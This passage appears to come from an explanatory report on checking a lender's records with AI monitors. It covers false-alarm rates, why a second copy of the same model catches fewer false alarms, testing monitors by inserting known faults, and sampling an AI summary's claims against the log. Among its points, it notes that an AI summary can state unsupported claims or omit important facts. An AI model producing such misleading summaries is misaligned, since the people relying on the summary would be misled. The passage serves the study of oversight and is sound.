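| 20% | 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 313 |
| 10% | 20% | 90 | 199,980 | 625 |
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 3 |

Reading all one million records would take one person 3,125 days, so even the second monitor saves a lot of work. But more than 99.9% of the records it flags have no fault, and a person who reads thousands of false alarms may overlook a real fault. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms usually saves more time than catching the last few faults.

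The lender could pass the flagged records to a second AI monitor. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor in the table and the two made their mistakes independently, the records flagged by both would include about 10,000 false alarms and 64 of the 100 faults. Copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes, so a second copy would probably remove fewer of the false alarms. A model from another developer may help.

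A lender has to measure these rates on its own kind of records, since a model that finds cheating in computer code may be poor at finding a debt counted twice. As in the search for copied articles, the lender can insert known faults and count how many the AI reader flags. If the reader finds all of 60 inserted faults, the lender can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults like those. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the reader would have to find all of about 300.

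An AI reader's summary is itself an explanation, and it can be as persuasive as the ones in the experiments. It can contain claims that the log doesn't support, or leave out something important. To check its claims, a person can choose 60 statements at random and compare each with the log entries it cites. This takes five hours at five minutes per statement. If all 60 are accurate, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the summary's statements are wrong.

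Checking for omissions takes much longer, because she has to sample the records that the summary doesn't mention. If 1 in 10,000 of those records has a fault, she again has to read about 30,000 of them.
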